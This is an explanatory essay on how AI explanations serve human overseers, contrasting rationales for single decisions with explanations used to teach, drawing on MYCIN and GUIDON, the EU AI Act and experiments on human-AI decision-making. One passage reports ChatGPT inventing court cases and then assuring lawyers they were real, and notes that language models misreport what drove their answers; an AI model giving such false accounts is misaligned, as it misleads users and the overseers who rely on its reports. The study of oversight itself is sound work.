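# AI explanations for teaching human overseers and for justifying single decisions

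## Two uses of an AI explanation and what each must get right

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods include scores for how much each input mattered to a prediction, examples of inputs that would have changed it, and the reasons a chatbot writes on request. Much of this work is meant for overseers, people whose job is to judge an AI system's outputs and accept, correct or reject them, as loan officers, content moderators and insurance reviewers do. Overseers read a rationale, which is the set of reasons an AI system states, whether or not those reasons are true and whether or not they produced the output.

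Suppose an insurer's AI system flags a water damage claim as possible fraud, with the explanation that the plumber's invoice is dated two days before the reported leak. The reviewer checks the date on the invoice and decides whether to send the claim to an investigator. A single-decision explanation like this one is a rationale for one output, which the overseer reads while deciding whether to accept that output.

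Suppose the insurer's training staff collect several hundred such reasons, compare them with how the claims turned out, and build a lesson from the ones the outcomes supported. Reviewers learn to compare invoice dates with report dates. They may also learn that the system flags too many people who have recently moved house. Months later, a reviewer handles a new claim with no rationale on the screen. Rationales used this way are instructional explanations, which teach a person a task, a domain or a model's weaknesses for use in later decisions.

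AI explanations are often partly wrong, and the damage differs between the two uses. A bad reason in a lesson can spoil hundreds of decisions instead of one, but the training staff had weeks to catch it, while the reviewer had perhaps two minutes to check the reason attached to a single claim. Whether the number of decisions affected or the time available for checking matters more depends on what "wrong" means.

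### Three standards for a rationale

A rationale can be true of the domain. "Fraud is more common in the first month of a policy" is a claim about insurance, and its truth doesn't depend on how the AI system used it. A rationale can also be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its output. "The score rose mainly because of the claimant's postcode" might be faithful without helping the reviewer decide whether a pipe burst. Finally, a rationale can be sufficient to check the case at hand. The remark about the invoice is sufficient even if the model reacted to the postcode and produced the remark afterwards, because the reviewer can look at the invoice herself.

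*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) expresses a closely related set of distinctions mathematically. The function f maps a case X to its correct answer, g maps X to the model's prediction, and z gives the model's error, with z(X) = 1 when f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 otherwise. For the insurer, f(X) is whether the claim is fraudulent, g(X) is whether the system flags it, and z(X) is whether the system got it wrong. The reviewer wants to know z(X), but most XAI methods compute their explanations from g alone.

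Their central result is that once a person can see the model's prediction, an explanation computed only from g can improve that person's understanding of f or z only if the person already knows something about the task. Given the case and the model, the explanation adds no information about the correct answer, and the prediction is by assumption the best guess g can make. A reader who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than follow the prediction. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who sorts texts by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string to the sports category, but still cannot tell whether the model is right.

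Unlike the alien, a reviewer who knows insurance can recognise that a postcode is a poor reason to suspect someone, and object if she sees that it drove the score. Whether a rationale is sufficient therefore depends on who reads it. The invoice date is even more useful because she can use it to check a document containing information that the flag does not, so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

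The experiments that accompany the theorem bear on it indirectly, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants agreed with the model more often when the experimenters disguised the material so that participants couldn't use their ordinary intuitions, and also when the explanation fitted their intuitions. The second finding should worry anyone who designs explanations for single decisions, because people will presumably also agree with a wrong flag if the reason given for it is plausible.

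The same paper describes how an explanation can add to a person's knowledge instead of drawing on it. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a strong sign that a review was fake. This was partly an accident of the data, because hired writers had composed the fakes about Chicago hotels, and partly because people tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood when they invent a stay. A learner who picks up the point about missing details has learned something about lying. If they learn only that "Chicago" means fake, they have an accurate description of the model, but it won't help them judge reviews of hotels in Denver.

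The standards therefore fall differently on the two uses:

- A single-decision explanation needs above all to be sufficient for checking the case. Faithfulness helps when the overseer can recognise an illegitimate reason, as with the postcode.
- A lesson about the domain needs to be true of the domain. It need not be faithful, since a mismatched invoice date is suspicious whether or not the model ever took account of it.
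- A lesson about the model's weaknesses must be true of the model. It can do this without describing any inner mechanism, because "the system misses forged receipts" is a claim about behaviour, and staff can test it by counting.

Chen and colleagues make a suggestion of this last kind. They propose telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on a given feature, for example that it is right 90 per cent of the time when "Chicago" is important. This adds some information about z to the explanation.

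### Two measures of success

The natural measure for an explanation of a single decision is assisted accuracy, the share of cases a person gets right while the AI's help is visible. For a lesson about a domain, the natural measure is an unaided post-test, a test on new cases after the AI's help is gone.

Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sketched an experiment that would measure doctors' accuracy both with an AI tool and later without it. Doctors look for pneumonia in X-ray images in four randomly assigned groups: one with no AI, one with an AI tool, one with the tool plus explanations of its individual outputs, and one with the tool plus an account of which factors affect its outputs overall. Comparing the groups shows how the tool and each kind of explanation affect assisted accuracy. Two weeks later, all the doctors repeat the task without AI.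 Franklin proposed to treat the absence of a drop in accuracy as a sign that the doctors had gained capability, but a doctor who ignored the tool throughout would also show no drop, without having learned anything. It would be safer to compare the doctors' later results with those of the group that never had the tool, tested on the same day.

A gain on one measure need not bring a gain on the other. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer judges 70 claims in 100 correctly on her own, and the AI system judges 85 correctly. If she copies every output, her assisted accuracy is 85 per cent, but her post-test score is still 70. If a good lesson instead raises her own skill to 80, her post-test score rises by ten points, but her assisted accuracy stays at 85 per cent if she keeps copying the system whenever it is available.

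Published work can easily settle whether an explanation helps people while they can see it, but leave open whether they decide better without it. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), an algorithm wrote plain-language descriptions of near-optimal strategies, and people who could see them decided better in two tasks. The researchers suggested that people might absorb a strategy through repetition, or come to see why it works, and then use it without the aid. An unaided post-test would settle whether they do.

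Lessons about a model's weaknesses need a variant of the post-test that removes the teaching material but keeps the model's outputs on the screen, since the overseer would otherwise have nothing to oversee. The test should measure how many wrong outputs the person catches.

### The case for teaching

Decades ago, researchers tried using the reasons of MYCIN, a medical expert system, as lessons, and several writers have revived the idea of learning from an AI system's reasons since 2022. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, treats explanation as teaching, with the system as teacher and the user as student.

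One reason for the revival is that overseers often get no training. For *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) worked with a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there have used a risk-prediction tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, with little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it. The researchers proposed borrowing "backward design" from education, which means deciding first what the learner should be able to do, then how to test it, and then what to show. One objective was for workers to be able to spot cases where the model is more or less reliable. In one exercise the researchers sketched, workers decide on real historical cases with the tool's prediction in view and get immediate feedback. In another, workers guess the tool's score and see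 how close they came.

In the Allegheny case, the tool predicts long-term risk through indirect proxies, whereas the staff worry about a child's immediate safety. Training that scored staff against the tool's own target would teach them to act like the tool, which is a questionable goal for overseers. For this reason, Kawakami and colleagues wanted workers to help set the learning goals. They were proposing a design and had no post-test results to report.

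Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, note that modern AI systems may be too large and complex for anyone to explain faithfully, completely and understandably at once, but that people have always used explanations to learn about things too complicated to describe in full. They argue that if learning is the goal, an account of the algorithm may be unnecessary. It could be enough to tell people the model's limitations, or to let them probe the system and compare its outputs. They also expect a learning goal to reduce overreliance, where people accept AI outputs that are wrong. People like simple explanations that take little effort, but these tend to encourage unwarranted trust. Explanations that make people think take more effort, so they would reserve them for cases where the gain in skill is worth it.

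They acknowledge the main danger, which is that explanations can hinder learning by drawing attention to misleading regularities. AI models learn many of these from their data, such as "Chicago means fake." This is the best objection to using explanations for teaching. Guaranteeing that explanations are faithful to the model would not answer it, because a faithful explanation can still be false about the domain.

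In behavioural science, a "nudge" changes the setting of a choice to steer behaviour, while a "boost" builds a competence that people can use or not as they like. Matija Franklin suggested that explanations of individual outputs resemble nudges. Accounts of a model's overall behaviour, and of what would have changed its output, are closer to boosts. The analogy still needs testing. Stefan Herzog and Franklin later took up the theme in *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence* (2024), published in the journal *Decision*.

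Better evidence that boosts can last comes from outside AI. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), a review, describes a training session of under two hours that taught people to restate conditional probabilities as counts of cases. Three months later, their performance had not dropped on problems such as working out the chance of having a disease after a positive test. The review also gives an example of a lesson that is useful without being faithful to any complex model. A decision tree of four yes-or-no questions about a bank's finances correctly flagged 82 per cent of the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis, and performed about as well as a more complex statistical model. But it also wrongly flagged half of the banks that survived, and people who learn the tree would repeat those errors. Boosts also work only on people who have the ability and motivation to learn, which a claims department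 cannot take for granted.

Eric Chu turned to teaching after a project on whether modern interpretability methods help people and AI work together, in which he concluded that they are not very useful. His undated note, *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors*, lists four possible uses of model explanations: improving performance on a given task, debugging, certifying a model's overall behaviour, and "AI pedagogy", in which the model tutors people on tasks where it outperforms them. He found the fourth the most interesting but had difficulty finding suitable tasks, though chess was an obvious candidate.

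### Reasons that language models write

Faithfulness is a more pressing question for chat systems, because they will give a rationale for anything. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that these rationales are not explanations in the usual XAI sense. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text without looking up the training data, parameters or internal activations that produced the answer, so the text cannot report them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

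Sarkar's claim of impossibility is probably too strong. When a model writes its reasons before its answer, those reasons are at least one cause of the answer. But Sarkar's practical conclusion still holds under a weaker premise, because experiments have repeatedly found models misreporting what drove their answers.

His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which assured them that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. The problem was that the lawyers accepted this answer as verification instead of searching the databases, and not really that they had an unfaithful account of the model's workings.

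Sarkar still thinks such texts are valuable as prompts for critical thinking. If a system writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the language model's mechanism would only distract them. He proposes that a system asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then give arguments for and against its answer. His evidence that this would help is indirect, and includes studies in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension and explanations framed as questions improved people's logical judgement. The text he proposes would still concern a single decision, but like a lesson about the domain, it would need to help the user think about the subject, whatever happened inside the model.

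### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, has a provision close to each use. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on its output. Overseers carry this knowledge from case to case, although the article also covers interpreting and overriding particular outputs. Article 86 gives a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. This right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the explanation is for the claimant rather than the reviewer. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right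 to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants these explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions, which amounts to applying the standard of sufficiency on the claimant's behalf.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case explained in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 already applies because it falls under the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the scope of the Article 86 right until then is open to argument.

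The duty in Article 14 is also harder to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts human oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can judge whether an explanation sent to a claimant is clear by reading it, but finding out whether reviewers understand where their system fails requires testing them.

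## MYCIN's medical rules, first as advice and then as lessons

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University used one set of rationales first to justify medical advice and then to teach. The rationales came from MYCIN, an expert system, which is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules supplied by specialists. A doctor typed in facts about a patient with a serious infection, and MYCIN suggested which organisms might be causing it and which antibiotics to give. It covered blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. By 1979 it had about 450 rules, which the team had developed with physicians over four years. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, turned these rules into a tutor for medical students.

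*Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) cites two formal evaluations in which MYCIN chose drugs about as well as the infectious disease faculty at Stanford's medical school. Both evaluations were about the choice of drugs, so they don't show whether doctors who read MYCIN's reasons got better at spotting its mistakes.

### Asking WHY and HOW

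MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To find the organism behind a case of meningitis, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about the organism, then tried to establish each rule's conditions, either from further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the record MYCIN kept, which linked each goal to the rules it had tried. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the current goal and the rule that connected the question to it. A second WHY moved up to the next goal. HOW showed how MYCIN had reached an earlier conclusion. In the paper's examples, HOW prints "You said so" for a laboratory result that the doctor had typed in, and traces a conclusion about whether an organism can grow in oxygen back to Rule 027.

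Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three answers:

1. The question will help to determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
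2. That will help to determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them.
3. That will help to determine which organisms are causing the infection. By Rule 543, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4) or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2), with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a further possibility.

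The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. When the doctor answers no, MYCIN concludes that Smith has not had steroids and drops Rule 543.

A doctor can use these answers to check the case. Suppose she knows that Smith takes steroids for asthma. The third answer shows her that a careless "no" to the original question would stop the program from considering a relevant rule, so she can answer more carefully. The answers are also faithful, since the program prints the rules it is applying.

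But when a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN could only look up which rule needed the fact and which goal that rule served. It could not explain why steroids should point to *E. coli*, or why it had settled on meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial. It asked about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried rules in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order someone had typed them in.

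### GUIDON teaches from the same rules

The team had wanted from the start for MYCIN's explanations to be instructive, so a tutor seemed a natural next step, and GUIDON was running by early 1979. Clancey (1979), in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, thought MYCIN alone was too passive for teaching, because a student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover all of its reasoning. In GUIDON, the student acts as the consultant on a case that MYCIN has already solved, asking for test results and proposing organisms. GUIDON compares these moves with what MYCIN would ask or conclude from the same data, and about 200 separate tutoring rules determine what it prints next.

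GUIDON also estimated which medical rules a student already knew. In one dialogue, a student looking at a burned patient suggests three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*. Several MYCIN rules support *Pseudomonas*, including rules about burns, low white blood cell counts and hospital-acquired infections. The last two rules also support *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student hasn't mentioned. GUIDON therefore infers that the student was thinking only of the burn, and asks what evidence there is for those two organisms.

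The rules made this sensible teaching possible, but Clancey was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the dialogue that changed his mind about the rules. A student suspects the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gives the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for *Neisseria*, but Rule 507 gives *Neisseria* a certainty of 0.74 when the patient is between 15 and 55.

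GUIDON treated the student's reason as worthless because Rule 507 had not fired. The rule has four other conditions, including that the infection is bacterial meningitis, and MYCIN had not yet established all of them. The rule did not distinguish the actual evidence, the patient's age, from the other conditions, which were background. In another published dialogue, set after the relevant data are in, GUIDON tells a student that the patient's age does lead one to suspect *Neisseria*, and cites the same rule. A student could therefore get opposite verdicts on the same reason at different stages of a consultation.

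Treating every mention of age as evidence would not have helped. Another rule links alcoholism in patients over 17 to *Diplococcus*, a different bacterium, but its age condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The two rules look alike, so a student who read the second as a medical lesson might conclude that being an adult is a sign of *Diplococcus*.

The order of MYCIN's questions was no better as a model for students. In one consultation it asks about neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol, hospital infection, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen and burns, jumping between possible organisms. This does not hurt the advice, since MYCIN tries all the relevant rules anyway, but a person can't work that way. A more faithful account of what MYCIN did would have made this part of the lesson worse.

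### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

In his first months on the project, Clancey wrote an essay asking why one simple rule was so difficult to understand. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all its words meant but couldn't see why it was correct. The rule was that a patient under eight should not get tetracycline, an antibiotic. (His later papers put the age at seven.)

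The missing reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor can follow the rule for years without knowing this, and the advice will usually be right. But suppose tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection is likely to kill the child. Stained teeth are much less harmful than death, so a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can see that they should break it. A doctor who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would do less harm than the infection.

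Clancey sorted what MYCIN's rules left out into three kinds of knowledge. Strategy is the plan that determines which questions and hypotheses come first. Structure is the set of categories that connect one rule to another. Support is the justification for an individual rule, such as the causal process behind it. For the two rules discussed so far, the missing knowledge is roughly this:

| | Steroids rule (543) | Tetracycline rule |
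|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Early in the diagnosis, look for factors that widen the range of possible causes | When choosing a drug, check for reasons not to give it |
| Structure | Taking steroids is one way to become a compromised host; the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, an unusual cause of meningitis | Age, like pregnancy, is a fact about the patient that can rule out a drug |
| Support | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth |

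The way rules are connected matters a great deal in teaching. MYCIN had another rule that linked a very low white blood cell count to the same three bacteria as the steroids rule. A student who memorises both rules has two unrelated facts. Clancey fills in the steps between the blood count and the bacteria. A low count is a form of immunosuppression, an immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host, and compromised hosts get infections from organisms already in the body, including these three. Steroids enter the same chain at immunosuppression. A student who has learned the chain can reasonably guess at the effects of other conditions that weaken the immune system, including ones for which MYCIN had no rule. GUIDON could not get any of this from MYCIN's rules, which did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

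The certainty factors had a similar problem. They combined how probable an organism was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. This makes sense for a doctor who has to choose a drug quickly, because she may want to cover a dangerous organism even if it's improbable. But a student could wrongly take 0.4 to mean that 40 per cent of meningitis patients on steroids have *E. coli*.

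No explanation can include everything. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, which could itself be explained further. Clancey's answer was that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the student already understands. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already know why people don't want black teeth. So whether a rationale is complete enough depends on what its reader knows, as it also does when an overseer uses a rationale to check a single case.

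### Rebuilding MYCIN as NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, took the rules apart and built a new program that kept each kind of knowledge separate. They illustrate the process with the alcoholism rule. They moved its first conditions, that the patient has meningitis and that the meningitis is bacterial, into an explicit classification of diseases, and they made the age condition a separate fact about the world. Another condition, that the evidence is only circumstantial, reflected a general principle for weighing soft evidence against laboratory findings, which MYCIN's developers had written into 40 pairs of rules without stating it. That left the medical link between alcoholism and *Diplococcus*, which exists because alcoholics breathe in their own secretions, and these carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs.

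For the strategy, the researchers recorded Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician with a reputation as a good teacher. When Beckett interrupted students, his advice often contained no medical terms. For example, he told them to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in". The researchers turned such advice into a diagnostic procedure that, by 1986, consisted of 75 general rules grouped into 29 tasks. None of the rules mentions a disease. One rule is that if two current hypotheses differ in some feature of the disease process, the program should ask a question that separates them.

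The new program also covered an earlier stage of diagnosis. MYCIN had relied on its user to suspect meningitis and order the spinal fluid test, which is arguably the most important thing for a student to learn. In one sample case, a four-year-old boy has double vision. NEOMYCIN recognises this as a neurological sign, adds meningitis to its hypotheses and asks how long he has had such signs. The answer, 13 days, favours chronic over acute meningitis. A student can follow the reason for each step.

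The rebuilding took many hours with the people who first wrote the rules, because nobody had written down what the individual conditions were for. Support got less attention than strategy and structure. GUIDON already had notes on the reasons behind some rules, including a paragraph on how bacteria colonise a burn, and Clancey wanted to keep his conversations with physicians out of the "bottomless pit of support explanations".

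### Did students learn more?

No published trial seems to have tested whether medical students diagnosed better after using GUIDON or NEOMYCIN. Clancey had named the right test in 1979: whether students seek relevant data and draw appropriate conclusions on new and difficult cases. This would have meant testing students afterwards, without the program's help. The papers offer much weaker evidence. Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan mention one student who worked down GUIDON's printed list of clinical factors after running out of ideas. Clancey warned that the dialogues became tedious unless the tutor was selective. His group tested a program for interpreting students' questions on "synthetic" students, which were altered versions of NEOMYCIN. Beckett's best student did reason the way Beckett taught, but had learned from Beckett rather than from a program. In *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, Clancey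 (1993) admits that none of the programs he had worked on was in routine use, "not even Mycin".

The case against the rules as teaching material therefore rests on dialogues that went wrong and on Clancey's analysis of why. I think this evidence shows that the material had serious defects, because GUIDON's reply about the 34-year-old was wrong by MYCIN's own rules. It can't show how much the defects would have hindered a class of students, who also had textbooks and teachers.

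The comparison between advice and teaching has another weakness, because the readers changed along with the use. Some of the extra demand that teaching placed on the rules came from readers who knew less. MYCIN's users were doctors who could supply much of the missing support themselves. So could its builders, who used the explanation system every day to refine their models, as Clancey (2019) recalled in a conference talk. A first-year student with a real patient and a WHY answer on the screen might have been as lost as one using GUIDON.

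But I doubt this accounts for all of it. Even an ignorant reader can decide about one patient without knowing why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order, whereas a student who has to question the next patient alone needs some order to follow. Similarly, the reason for the tetracycline rule doesn't affect the decision about an ordinary child with a mild infection and several suitable drugs to choose from. But a lesson also has to prepare the student for the rare child who is an exception to the rule, because nobody knows in advance when one will turn up.

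### Incomplete reasons and false ones

The tetracycline rule is sound as a general policy but incomplete, because it omits something that a reader may need. A rationale can also be false. Medical students long used the idea of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation of why the glucose falls. Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid, since the sign is real and the story makes it hard to forget.

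Clancey's discussion of experts complicates the idea that false reasons are harmless in teaching as long as they lead to the right rule. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they evidently weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. Sarkar's word "exoplanation" would fit these answers quite well. Clancey thought experts skip the intermediate steps because these hardly ever change from one patient to the next, so working through the chemistry of tetracycline before each prescription would only slow a doctor down.

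Even if experts can do without the reasons, students can use them to remember a rule and to handle cases it doesn't fit. A false explanation can aid memory as well as a true one, but to help with cases outside the rule, the explanation has to be true, at least in the part that bears on the case. A student who used "bacteria eating glucose" to predict how quickly the glucose should recover once an antibiotic has killed the bacteria would be relying on a discredited mechanism. A student given only the tetracycline rule is also handicapped by having no mechanism to rely on, but can see that it is missing. Clancey noticed this gap in 1975 and went looking for an explanation.

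Gaps aren't always so visible, though. Rule 507 omitted which condition carried the evidence, and GUIDON turned that omission into a false statement about the patient's age. A student can make the same mistake by filling a gap with a plausible guess.

Clancey describes a real exception, an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, an organism that people normally encountered in the San Joaquin Valley. GUIDON's students were supposed to ask whether the patient had ever lived in the Valley, but this time the answer would have misled them, because freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A physician who understood how people catch the disease could make sense of the new cases, but MYCIN's rules did not cover them.

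A doctor overseeing MYCIN who had learned only its rules could check that the program had applied them correctly, but would withhold tetracycline from the dying child just as MYCIN would. To catch that error, the doctor needs to know something that isn't in the program's rules. By 1993 Clancey had come to a similar view of what MYCIN could teach. He still thought that strategy, structure and support were the right categories, but no longer regarded the justification of a rule as an objective account of why it was true. If he could start again, he wrote, he would give students the original MYCIN, show them what it did well, and then challenge them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it had failed.

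## Seventy-four experiments on AI advice, re-analysed for human learning

Researchers have since run many experiments on whether people who read an AI system's reasons catch more of its mistakes, a question the MYCIN evaluations left open. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at a case, the AI's recommendation and perhaps an explanation, and then makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They looked for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These describe 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 results to compare.

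Some experiments measured accuracy and others errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for a bias in the raw figure. Suppose the AI alone scores 80 per cent, people alone score less, and the standard deviation is 10 points. If people working with the AI average 77.7 per cent, g is −0.23.

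Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be chance. The pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). So the AI systems usually helped people, but in the average experiment, leaving the whole task to whichever of the two was better at it would have worked better still.

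Neither explanations nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less effort into this line of work. But the results varied widely, and almost none of the variation came from sampling error, so explanations could help on some tasks and do harm on others even though their average effect is near zero.

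It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, human-AI pairs beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, pairs did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for different tasks. People scored 81 per cent on photographs of birds, the AI 73 and the pair 90. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI again 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the earlier example of the alien, who could do no better than copy the model. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so they presumably now outperform people on more tasks, as the AI did on the hotel reviews.

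Many of the experiments scored only overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. But an insurer might want a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy if she catches the rare mistakes that cost the most.

### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

If the AI is much more accurate than the participants, anything that makes them copy it will raise their scores, even a bad explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many of the encouraging studies had this problem, so they chose material on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

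The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that favoured an answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared. After each item, participants learned whether they had been right.

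On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent. With the AI's answer and confidence they scored 89, better than people or the AI alone, and with highlights for the AI's answer they scored 88. The difference between 89 and 88 was not significant. In the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations added no detectable benefit. Phrases that a researcher had picked by hand did no better than the AI's own highlights, so poor explanations were probably not the whole problem.

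The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the highlights helped people on the items the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues think that seeing obvious errors may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

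In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If these effects held for an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about three points (0.85 × 4.3 − 0.15 × 4.6). A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see this gain but miss that its doctors, who are there to catch the AI's errors, were catching fewer of them.

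### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal experiments, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). Suppose an AI system tells you that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the path, you can check whether the line crosses a wall.

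The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to go through the whole review. The maze path can confirm that a route exists, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists.

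Fok and Weld reviewed earlier studies covering 29 tasks. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's advice in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three, which include two from Bansal and colleagues, the pair did better, but it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, after the results were out. One of the five successes, a trivia quiz, is also open to dispute, because Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed it among the studies where the AI alone was better.

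Even a poor AI is useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80 per cent of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time but whose explanations always make clear whether it is right. By taking the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise working alone, the person reaches 82 per cent (10 per cent from the AI, plus 80 per cent of the remaining 90). Checking the AI's mistakes takes some time but does not reduce accuracy. This is the strongest argument for tolerating errors in an explanation of a single decision, and it holds only if the errors are easy to see.

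Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, as with the plumber's invoice. They note, however, that a wrong explanation can lead someone to reject a right answer. They allow that faithful explanations may help people better understand an AI's abilities over time. They also suggest that people might learn patterns from an AI that outperforms them and use these in later decisions, which is the instructional use.

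### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a version of this idea with actual mazes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Across five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall.

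In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Half saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the large ones. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the reduction was 1.74, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.89 to 2.76. (A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, if the model's assumptions hold. These figures are not percentage points.)

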